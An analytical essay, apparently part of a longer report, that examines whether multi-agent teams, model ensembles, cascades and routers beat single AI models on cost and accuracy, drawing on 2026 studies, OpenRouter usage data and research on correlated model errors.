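The steps in each Minecraft task had to be done in order. To build a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. A team used one agent to look up the recipe, which takes a single step, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages among the agents used up computation they needed for planning.

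### The cost of coordination

A single agent took 7.2 turns on average to finish a task, a centralised team took 27.7 and a hybrid team took 44.3. With a fixed budget, more turns leave less reasoning for each one. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of turns, T, for a team of n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Because the exponent is above 1, the number of turns grows faster than the size of the team. Going from three agents to six would raise the number of turns from about 24 to 69. The researchers conclude that, on a fixed budget, a team of more than three or four agents leaves each one too little to reason well.

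They also report that centralised teams achieved 21.5 successes per thousand tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), against 67.7 for single agents. Overall, the teams and single agents succeeded at almost the same rate, 46.3 and 46.6 percent, so their successes per token would also have been almost equal if they had used the same number of tokens. The matched budget seems to have left out some of the tokens the teams used, in which case the comparison favoured the teams.

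Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents building a web application from 1 to 32. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, which they describe as the efficient range. But total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so a team of eight still used more than a team of four. The larger team would be more efficient only if it also produced more or better software, which tokens per agent doesn't measure.

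### Errors with and without a checker

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These "error amplification" figures are estimates, from records of the agents' work, of how much extra computation came from failures of coordination. They are the figures in the study most likely to mislead, because they can be mistaken for ratios of wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63.0 percent of tasks and single agents failed 53.4 percent, so independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents.

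The explanation for the difference is still believable. An orchestrator that compares the agents' answers can notice when one contradicts another or leaves out an important fact. Single agents left out earlier information in 15.8 to 25.2 percent of cases, and centralised teams in 8.3 percent. The independent teams could not make such corrections because nothing compared their answers. They might have done better with a majority vote, so the result is a poor guide to independent attempts in general.

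More communication did not always reduce errors. In hybrid teams, which had both an orchestrator and direct messages between members, their members misunderstood one another or lost track of shared information in 12.4 percent of cases, compared with 1.8 percent in centralised teams.

### The 45 percent rule

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. A better agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, but the team still has to spend effort on coordination. If this is right, teams will lose their advantage on any given task as models improve, as the single-model view predicts. But people give better models harder tasks, so there may always be work on which a single agent scores below 45 percent.

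The rule comes from a statistical model in which the estimated benefit of more agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236 × P, where P is the single agent's score in standardised units. The benefit is zero when P is 0.17, or a raw score of about 45 percent. The 0.040 could easily be zero or negative (p = 0.49), so the threshold is only approximate.

The evidence for the −0.236 coefficient is also weaker than it looks, because the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. When Kim and colleagues accounted for this, the p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105. They still call falling returns their most robust finding, but a different coefficient passed this test, and it shows only that teams do well on the tasks where single agents do well.

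Other results give the rule some support. It was right for 15 of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark in the software and command-line tests. Three newer models also fitted the pattern in the web research test. With the best team, GPT-5.2 rose only from 45 to 48 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36 to 50 and Gemini 3 Flash from 34 to 48. The office tasks are an exception, because debating teams did slightly better than single agents even though single agents scored 62.9 percent.

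The same statistical model includes a penalty for teams on tasks that need many tools, on the reasoning that an agent with a small share of the budget can't work out how to use them all. But this effect was also no longer statistically significant after the correction. The office tasks had 16 tools, the most of any benchmark, and debating teams still beat single agents on them.

The study's statistical model explains about 37 percent of the variation in results it had not seen (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the AI model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 percent, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The full version did better at picking the best arrangement, and was right for 87 percent of the configurations held back. But it predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three newer AI models, and they were not the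 best for any of them. An engineer could use the study to decide which arrangement to test first, but would still have to run the test.

### Several copies of one model

*At Equal Inference Cost*, a September 2026 study, compared one agent with a team that divided the work among roles such as planner and executor. With the same total number of calls to the model, the team scored 0.015 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within chance (p = 0.80). *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that when the team got two to three times as much computation, both scored 0.739.

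Teams do better in two studies of longer technical work. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams wrote better programs than a solo agent that used the same model. But they cost more to run, and teams whose members waited for one another took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long. Letting members work without waiting saved time but lowered the score by about six points when they had minimal guidance. These teams may have done better only because they used more computation.

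*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) makes a fairer comparison. Each agent was a copy of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and had 12 hours. A team of ten beat the best of ten agents working alone on 8 of 12 tasks. On one task, teams of ten scored 13.1 on average, while the best of a hundred separate agents scored only 11.8. Results varied a lot from run to run, so a single team could lose to the best separate agent.

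Longer tasks may explain why the teams did better here. Over 12 hours, one agent can find something that saves the others a lot of work, whereas in a short task the agents use much of their budget explaining the problem to one another. Whatever the reason, these gains come from how the agents are organised, so a company that uses only one model can have them too.

### Teams of different models

Kim and colleagues also tried 13 mixed teams on the web research benchmark and compared each with a similar team made up only of the stronger model. All seven centralised mixed teams scored lower than the stronger model's team, by 12.6 percentage points on average. The drop was smaller when the weaker model was the orchestrator and the stronger one did the research. In the six debating teams, mixing raised the score by 2.0 points on average, and Kim and colleagues attribute most of this gain to the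 stronger member.

This is weak evidence against diversity, because 12 of the 13 teams combined a strong and a weak model from the same company. The only team that combined models from different companies, with Gemini 2.5 Pro directing GPT-5, did worst, scoring 20 points below its baseline. The paper's baselines are also inconsistent. It gives the score of a centralised team of only Claude Sonnet 4.5 as 32 percent in one place and about 43 percent in another, so a mixed team's score of 42 percent is either well above the baseline or slightly below it.

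*PACE* (2026) re-examines the results of an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, in which each call in a debate went at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. Mixing the two models beat the average result of using each one alone with all four debate methods. Compared with the better model alone, the mix did better with three methods and worse with the fourth. There is no record of how much computation each method used.

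Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, studied groups of models that answer questions about images. Each model answers separately, and the system keeps the answer with the highest confidence score. They tested 24 groups on 20 datasets, with 34 ways of measuring confidence. For most of the datasets they examined closely, at least one of these methods let the group beat its best member. But a method that worked for one group or dataset often failed on another, and some groups did worse than their best member. A company would have to choose the method before seeing the answers. Smith and Ferrie suggest starting with several answers from one strong model, which is easier to get right.

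*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) describes teams of three chosen from 11 open-weight models of similar size and tested on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Teams picked at random averaged about 71.9 percent. Choosing the three most accurate models raised this by 2.8 points to 74.7, and also favouring models that made different mistakes added another 0.8 points, bringing it to 75.5. Diversity helped on average, but much less than picking accurate models. Similar models may have had less to gain from diversity than models with very different training.

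The most impressive gains come from *Mixture-of-Models* (Pecerskis and Smirnovs, 2026). Three open-weight models each propose an answer, score the other two answers without being told which model wrote them, and then answer again using the scores and criticisms. The system stops when the models largely agree. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one team's score rose from 73.3 to 90.0 percent, and a team of smaller models rose from 53.9 to 80.0 percent. Both teams scored higher than any of their individual members.

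The stronger team needed 2.7 rounds on average, so its three models wrote about eight answers per problem and also reviewed one another's work. Testing whether diversity produced the gain would require giving the best member alone eight attempts and the same number of reviews. The gain is large enough to make that test worthwhile.

### Using different models to save money

A mixed team can also be useful if it matches the best model for less money. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), one model plans each task and another carries it out. On hard math problems, Claude Opus 4.6 in both roles got 80.2 percent right at $1.28 a problem. Opus planning for a much smaller Qwen model got 80.6 percent right at about 11 cents a problem. On a software benchmark, GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 scored 76.2 percent, eight points above the best team that used one model for both roles.

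These are the best of many pairs, and choosing winners after seeing the scores makes mixing models look better than it is. The prices also assume a thousand tasks running at once, which keeps rented processors busy. An insurer with forty claims a day would pay more per claim. Because every baseline has a planner and an executor, the results don't show how well one agent would do the whole task alone.

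These pairs did well when the stronger model planned, whereas Kim and colleagues got better results when it did the research. As with the pairs, a strong supervisor was enough in *Dr. MAS* (2026). On search tasks, keeping the agent that checked the others' work at 7 billion parameters and cutting the other two from 7 billion to 3 billion hardly changed the results and lowered the cost by 41.8 percent. But *Dr. MAS* trained its agents to work together, which Kim and colleagues did not do. Where the strong model helps most probably also depends on the task. A good plan may be enough to get a small model through a mathematics problem, but a model researching the web has to judge each page it finds.

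In *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds Through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (Fang, Wei and Chen, 2026), models take turns working on the same answer. If the first model writes code with a mistake, the system identifies the fault, picks a model that tends to be good at fixing that kind of fault, and checks whether the new version is better. Teams of open-weight models matched GPT-5.2's average score across four benchmarks at about a seventh of the estimated cost, which depends on assumed prices. On every benchmark, the teams also beat single models that revised their own answers, which is better evidence for mixing models than beating a single attempt would be.

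Some systems combine models by averaging their probabilities for each word, or part of a word, before choosing it. This normally means running every model every time, but a system can get the same probabilities by picking one model at random and letting it choose the word. If one model gives "pipe" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, the average is 0.7. Picking either model with equal chance also gives "pipe" a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Combining models this way therefore need not take much more computation than using one. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, used this method to make such systems 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast without changing the quality. They describe the improvement over a single model as relatively modest.

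### Against the next single model

Even a combination that beats every current model may lose to the next one. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which a solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. In early February 2026, a combination built by the independent researcher Johan Land led the benchmark with 72.9 percent, at $38.99 a puzzle. The best single model at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think then reached 84.6 percent.

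In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) attributes his result to two techniques. The system tries each puzzle as text, as an image and as a program, because an approach that fails in one form may work in another. A judge model then reads the reasoning behind all the answers together. If six of ten attempts make the same mistake, a vote would choose the wrong answer, but the judge can still pick a correct one from the other four. Land also found that repeatedly refining answers made them more alike and lowered the score, whereas Fang and colleagues' method depends on refinement.

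Both techniques could work with copies of one model, so Land's score is good evidence for varied attempts and careful judging but doesn't show how much differences between models contributed. Deep Think's higher score doesn't show that combining had become useless, since the same techniques might have improved the newer model. A product sold as one model can also make many attempts internally, so it is harder to say what counts as a single model. The order of releases still matters to a buyer, because Land's system was 18.7 points ahead of the best single model and the next release more than erased that lead.

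A later result compares one model in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI system has to learn how unfamiliar games work by playing them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9 percent in a second one, at a cost of $19,000. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. In July, OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

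Astra scored 96.7 percent in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness with the most reasoning. So the software around a model can matter more than how long it reasons, which gives some support to Gilbert's claim that the harness matters more than the model. Astra may not have improved on Sol as much as many headlines suggested, because they compared Astra's 99.9 percent in the second harness with Sol's 7.8 percent in the standard one.

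The gap between Astra's two scores suggests a difficulty for teams of different models, although neither score tests such a team. A model can pass written notes to a competitor's model, but probably not hidden reasoning that only its own maker's software can use. A mixed team would therefore work more like Astra in the standard harness, and its members' different strengths would have to make up for the lost context.

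## Do costs and markets keep many models in use?

A company might use several models even if one is best at everything, because that one costs too much for routine work. Whether this saves money depends mostly on what mistakes cost. A company that uses several models may still buy them all from one supplier.

### When a cascade saves money

Suppose the small model and the check in the insurer's cascade together cost 1 cent per claim, the large model costs 10 cents, and 30 percent of claims fail the check and go to the large model. The average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 cents per claim, 6 cents less than using the large model for everything.

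Now suppose the cascade makes a mistake in 7 percent of claims and the large model alone in 5 percent. Over 10,000 claims, the insurer saves $600 and gets 200 more mistakes. The cascade is therefore cheaper overall only while a mistake costs less than $3. In general, it is cheaper while the cost of a mistake, H, satisfies

H < ((1 − p) × L − s) / (e₁ − e₂)

where *s* is the cost of the small model and the check, *L* is the cost of the large model, *p* is the share of claims passed up, and *e₁* and *e₂* are the error rates of the cascade and of the large model alone. If the cascade makes no more mistakes than the large model, the insurer should use it whenever (1 − p) × L is greater than *s*, which here means passing up fewer than 90 percent of claims.

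Three dollars is a low cost for a mistake. It pays for only five minutes of an adjuster's time at $36 an hour, and a wrong date that leads the insurer to refuse a valid claim could cost thousands. The insurer can make the check stricter, so that a claim goes to the large model whenever the expected saving from fewer mistakes is more than the 10 cents it pays for that model. If a mistake costs $3, the large model has to reduce the chance of one by at least 3.3 percentage points. If a mistake costs $100, a tenth of a point is enough, so nearly every claim goes to the large model and the cent the insurer spends on the small model is mostly wasted.

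An insurer that runs the small model itself also has fixed costs. Suppose it pays $6,000 a month for a rented processor and part of an engineer's time. With 200,000 claims a month, that adds 3 cents per claim, which halves the saving and lowers the limit on the cost of a mistake to $1.50. With 100,000 claims a month, the saving disappears. An insurer with forty claims a day would save only about $72 a month before fixed costs, so it would do better to rent a small model by the call or not use one. The formula can include fixed costs if the monthly fixed cost divided by the number of claims that month is subtracted from the numerator.

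The calculation also assumes that every claim costs the same to process, but difficult claims tend to have longer files. Suppose the large model costs 4 cents for an easy claim and 24 cents for one of the 30 percent that fail the check. Its average is still 10 cents, but the cascade now costs 1 + 0.3 × 24 = 8.2 cents. The cascade saves only 1.8 cents per claim, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake costs less than 90 cents. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives a more extreme example with assumed prices. If a large model costs 25 times as much per token as a small one and receives 2 percent of requests, routing cuts the bill by a factor of 16.9. If those requests are 100 times as long as the others, the factor falls to 1.46.

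### Telling easy cases from hard ones

A router or a check saves money only if it can identify which cases the small model will get right. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a small model that is right 90 percent of the time, a large one that is right 99 percent of the time, and a router that has the small model's exact success rate but can't distinguish one request from another. For the system to be right 98 percent of the time, the router has to send about 89 percent of requests to the large model, which saves almost nothing.

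Average error rates can also hide where the mistakes are. The small model might handle 99 percent of claims correctly but fail on every claim written in Vietnamese. An insurer that looked only at the average would probably keep the cascade, so it should measure errors separately for each group of customers it wants to protect.

Some routers have done badly in recent tests. Kumar and Saminathan (2026), in *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing*, ran four open-source routers on 290 tasks that ranged from answering questions to using websites. Three of the routers chose the same price level for all or nearly all tasks. Always using the mid-priced model would have matched the best router's success rate on three of the four benchmarks and come within 0.003 of it on the fourth. The remaining router varied its choices, so Kumar and Saminathan compared it with a random assignment that sent the same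 share of tasks to each price level as the router did. They found no clear advantage from the router's choices, though on three benchmarks they couldn't rule out a meaningful one.

The routers mostly ran on default settings, and the best one had only three example requests for each price level, so careful tuning might improve the results. The comparison with random assignment is still worth copying. If an insurer's router does no better than sending a random 30 percent of claims to the stronger model, the insurer doesn't need to pay for the router.

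Using a very capable model as the router doesn't solve the problem either. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) tested eight language models at choosing which model should do each coding task. All eight did worse than a simple fixed rule, and Claude Opus 4.6, the best coder among them, did worst.

Tests of cascades have been more encouraging. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades built from eight models on five benchmarks, using nine ways of measuring confidence. Two-model cascades scored 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points higher than the best single model for the same budget. Part of this gain comes from using budgets that fall between two models' prices. If one model costs 2 cents per question and the next costs 10, a buyer with 6 cents per question who has to pick one can afford only the cheaper model, but a cascade can also send some questions to the more expensive one.

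Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points. Bouchard argues that a low confidence score often means the question is hard for every model, so passing it to the next model costs more without producing a right answer. A third model helped on four of the five benchmarks when simulated scores predicted very well whether the current model was right. The benefit disappeared when the simulated scores also reflected how hard the question was for all the models. The results give companies little reason to build long cascades, though the eight models were mostly old ones such as GPT-4o and every question had a right or wrong answer.

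In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) put a price on each mistake, as in the insurance calculation. They found that a single large model often beat a cascade once a mistake cost as little as 10 cents. But one cascade beat the large model alone even for mistakes costing up to $10,000. Its first model was Llama 3.1 405B, which did comparatively badly by itself but was better at indicating when it was unsure. A cascade can make fewer mistakes than its large model if it keeps the first model's correct answers to questions that the large model would get wrong.

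Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies automating meaningful work should usually pay for the most powerful model available. This advice is reasonable when a mistake costs hundreds of dollars and nobody will catch it, but it applies less to work where a later step catches most mistakes cheaply. For example, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), cascades that grade answers against a list of criteria matched the best single model on seven of nine datasets at less than half its cost, though they seldom beat it.

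Companies can also use cascades to improve answers rather than save money. The cascade in *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) scored 3.69 points higher than GPT-5, the best single model available to it, but cost more in total.

### What companies actually use

The most detailed public figures on model use come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through it. By late 2025, open-weight models processed about a third of the tokens, and no single open-weight model had more than a quarter of the open-weight total. The researchers, who work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, expect companies to keep using open-weight and proprietary models together, with proprietary models for the most demanding work.

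Economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, also using OpenRouter data, found that proprietary models processed nearly 80 percent of tokens, according to MIT Sloan. Open-weight models reached about 90 percent of the proprietary models' performance on release and cost 87 percent less to run. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle 2025) describes this as value that organisations lose by overlooking open-weight models. Some organisations surely pay too much out of habit, but the last 10 percent of performance can be worth the price, as it is for the insurer if a mistake costs $100.

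Open-weight models have since become much more popular on OpenRouter. The investor Tunguz calculated in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that they processed 69.1 percent of the tokens he could classify in mid-2026. In the week ending 22 November 2026, Chinese models processed 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Many Chinese models are open-weight, but the two categories are not the same. That week's total was about twice the number of tokens in the entire 2025 study, so the 2025 and 2026 shares are of very different volumes.

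OpenRouter's customers can change models with almost no effort, so they are more likely than most users to try a cheap new one. The figures leave out people who use the ChatGPT or Claude apps and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes proprietary models look less popular than they are. They also leave out people who run downloaded models on their own machines, which makes open-weight models look less popular than they are. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) put OpenRouter's share of all tokens at only 1 to 2 percent. That is a rough figure from a summary of a talk show, but Tunguz also thinks open-weight models do only a fraction of the work overall.

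Mozilla reported in July 2026 that open-weight models had roughly a third of use, measured in tokens, but only 4 percent of revenue. If both figures describe the same market, proprietary models bring in about twelve times as much revenue per token as open-weight ones. Carey's *Mozilla Report* notes that Mozilla also used OpenRouter's data, so the usage figure probably doesn't independently confirm the earlier study.

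Companies' response to Kimi K3 shows how they combine the two kinds of model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Moonshot planned to publish the model's parameters later that month so that other companies could run it too. By the end of July, Microsoft's cloud customers could use K3 through Microsoft's platform, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (TechNode, 2026). They didn't need their own processors or a contract with Moonshot.

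Executives interviewed for Financial Express' *AI buyers turn to hybrid model strategy* said companies were using a mix of models. Infosys, an Indian technology company, uses large, medium and small models for different tasks, along with fixed rules. Others said companies were moving summaries and data extraction to cheaper models and keeping expensive ones for complex reasoning. One executive cautioned that companies were not rushing to open-weight models. The co-founder of a software start-up warned that running and testing an open-weight model could cancel out the savings. Most of these people work for Indian companies or sell business software, and the article doesn't count companies that stayed with one supplier.

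Other companies have cut costs without using more models. Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta have capped how much AI their employees use or pushed them towards cheaper models, according to a Financial Times report summarised in NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax*. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek and says it saves millions. This is good evidence that suppliers compete, but Lindy replaced one model with another rather than combining them.

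### How long a lead lasts

No company has had the best model for long since early 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

These changes give companies a reason to keep their software compatible with several models, but not to use several at once. An insurer could use one model for everything and replace it every few months. The lead can also pass among only a handful of companies. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that the best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

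The lag for open-weight models from any country is shorter, at about four months according to Epoch AI in May 2026. With each leader staying ahead for seven weeks, the lead changes two or three times before an open-weight model matches today's best. The lag matters little for a fixed job such as reading dates off a form, but much more to a company that competes on the quality of its software or research, since its rivals may be using a model four months ahead.

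The lag also depends on the test. In October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Moonshot promised to publish the model's parameters on 4 November. With three trillion parameters, K3.1 Pro is far too large for an ordinary company's computers, so most customers would still rent it.

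### Cheap tokens and expensive tasks

GPT-4-quality text cost $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs $0.40 now, according to Carey's account of the Mozilla report. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, November 2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of five to ten each year.

People disagree about whether a completed task has become cheaper too. If somebody notices each failure and tries again, the average cost of a completed task is

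price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose that three years ago the insurer used 2,000 tokens to summarise a claim, which cost 4 cents at $20 per million. Now it uses an agent that reads the whole file, searches earlier claims and checks its own work, which takes 300,000 tokens. This costs 12 cents at $0.40 per million, or $3 with a more capable model at $10 per million. The old summary would be fifty times cheaper at the lower price, but the insurer's bill has gone up because it now buys a different service. Much of the disagreement is about whether to compare the cost of the same task over time or the cost of the tasks people pay for.

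Cascades save less as token prices fall, which favours using one good model for everything, but they save more as agents take on longer tasks. If every model in the insurer's cascade became ten times cheaper, the saving would fall to 0.6 cents per claim, while the engineer's wages would stay the same. The cascade would then be worthwhile only if a mistake cost less than 30 cents. But if an agent's work costs $3 per claim with a large model and 30 cents with a small one, and the other assumptions stay the same, the cascade saves $1.80 per claim and is worthwhile until a mistake costs $90. NDTV Profit reports that Goldman Sachs expects agents to increase token use 24-fold by 2030. That increase would help keep mixtures of models in use.

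### Why there may still be few suppliers

Training a leading model costs the same however many people use it. If training costs $1 billion, a supplier that handles 10 billion tasks must recover 10 cents from each, while one that handles 100 billion must recover only 1 cent. The larger supplier can charge less or spend more on its next model, so high training costs tend to leave only a few companies making leading models.

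Open-weight models limit that advantage because anyone can run one without paying for its training, but the developer still has to pay. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its cost to developers at the time, so developers must be counting on later gains. Moonshot, for instance, doesn't have enough processors to serve its model to everyone who wants it, but openness lets the model spread through other companies' processors. The researcher Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suggests that Chinese developers may also have support from state subsidies and from training on the outputs of proprietary models, whose developers would then have paid part of the cost. If any of this support disappeared, companies could keep using the open-weight models they had already downloaded,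 but new ones might fall further behind.

The blog Interconnects predicts that a few leading laboratories will become an oligopoly, like the large cloud companies, while a bigger open-weight economy spreads its revenue over many smaller businesses. Mozilla's figures on use and revenue fit the prediction about leading laboratories better than the one about open-weight models, which so far earn very little.

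The leading laboratories also sell cheap models. Elbakoury and colleagues note that one provider's most expensive model can cost ten to a hundred times as much as its cheapest. The insurer could buy both models in its cascade from the same company, with one contract and one security review. Cloud platforms are convenient too, because they bundle models with storage and other services. A Microsoft customer can add Kimi K3 without taking on a new supplier.

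A supplier can also do the routing itself, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them, with smaller versions for people who had used up their allowance. The router based its choice on how hard the question was and whether the user had asked for careful thought. OpenAI hoped to combine these abilities in a single model later, as the single-model view would predict. On the first day the router broke for several hours, and many users thought GPT-5 was worse than the models it had replaced.

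Users of such a product depend on a router whose owner has different costs from theirs. If a customer pays a flat monthly fee, OpenAI saves money each time the router picks the cheaper model, but the customer bears most of the cost of a wrong answer. A mistake might cost the insurer $100, so it would want nearly every claim to go to the better model. OpenAI would lose only some of the customer's goodwill, so it would reasonably send fewer claims there.

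The router also had drawbacks for OpenAI, because reasoning made answers slower and more expensive to produce. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped routing automatically for free users and those on its cheapest paid plan, giving them the fast model unless they asked for the reasoning one.

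## Do different models fail independently?

Suppose the insurer adds a second model to check the first, and both give a yes-or-no answer on whether the policy covers the damage in each claim. The second model helps only if it fails on different claims from the first, as with the layers of defence that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

Most pairs of models share some of their mistakes. Let p be each model's error rate and r the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. When the first model is wrong, the chance that the second is wrong too is p + r × (1 − p). With p at 10 percent and r at 0.4, that chance is 46 percent, so the second model is right in 54 percent of the cases the first gets wrong. That share would be 90 percent if the errors were unrelated, and it falls to 29 percent with r at 0.68.

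Voting has the same weakness. Three models that are each wrong 10 percent of the time produce a wrong majority on 2.8 percent of claims if their errors are unrelated, and on 10 percent if they always fail together. A vote can also be less accurate than the best model alone. If one model is right 90 percent of the time, and two weaker ones are right 80 percent of the time and always agree, the pair decides every vote, so the majority is right only 80 percent of the time. *RAL2M* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions this danger in work on customer-service systems.

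### Counting independent voices

A formula from statistics converts a group of N models into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between the errors of any two members. If the errors are unrelated, averaging N estimates divides the variance of the error by N. If they are correlated, averaging doesn't reduce the part of the error that the estimates share. Ten copies of a model with r = 0.68 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent estimates. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent estimates can't exceed 1/r, which is about 1.5 here.

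The formula is exact for averages of numerical estimates whose errors are equally large and equally correlated, and approximate for yes-or-no answers. It also leaves out constant bias. If every model overestimates every repair bill by $500, the average is also $500 too high, but this doesn't change the correlation between the models' errors.

The figure of 0.68 comes from Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. In a prediction market, people bet on the answer to a question and the price reflects their combined opinion. Begin and colleagues built an artificial market with ten traders, all copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Each trader started with $100 and could bet on 50 questions, every one with one right and one wrong answer. A trader bet only if its stated confidence was higher than the current price.

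The market was right 67.6 percent of the time and a single copy of the model was right 70.2 percent of the time, a difference within the margin of error. The market's accuracy stayed between 66.0 and 69.6 percent as the number of traders varied from 5 to 40.

The researchers also ran models from four families separately and compared their errors.

| Models compared | Error correlation | Ten agents count as |
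|---|---|---|
| Mistral with Mistral | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| GLM-4 with GLM-4 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5 | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| Llama with Llama | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Same model, average | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Different families | 0.40 | 2.2 |

Mixing model families lowered the correlation, but ten agents would still be worth little more than two independent ones. Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation almost as much, from 0.60 to 0.44. This somewhat supports Drexler's claim that prompting can restore variety among copies of one model. Accuracy also rose, from 70.4 to 73.2 percent, but that could be chance.

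A low correlation is not valuable in itself, because models that guess at random have unrelated errors too. One model in the study had a correlation of only 0.18 between its runs, but it was right only 54.3 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers, where random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time.

The paper's main claim is that models fail alike because of preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. In a 70-billion-parameter version of the open model Tulu 3, that stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75, but it also raised accuracy from 67.9 to 78.1 percent, which is a worthwhile trade for anyone who uses a single copy.

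The numbers may not apply to other work. The models from all four families had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the questions were about common misconceptions. Models trained on the same web pages may be especially likely to make the same mistakes on such questions.

### Different companies, same wrong answers

Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of 349 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and 71 models from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Both leaderboards use multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the researchers looked only at questions that both got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer.

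Helm's questions have three wrong options, so two models choosing wrong options at random would choose the same one a third of the time. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 percent of the time on average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. On Helm, with other factors equal, two models from the same company agreed on 2 percentage points more of the questions they both got wrong than two from different companies. Two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on about 13 points more than two average ones. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added 7 points, a shared architecture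 8, and higher accuracy only 5. A buyer can't assume that either pattern will hold for the models on offer.

Buying models from different companies also doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Elliot Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

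Shared mistakes also distort the results when one model grades another. The graders in this study overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they marked an answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake.

### Shared faults or hard questions?

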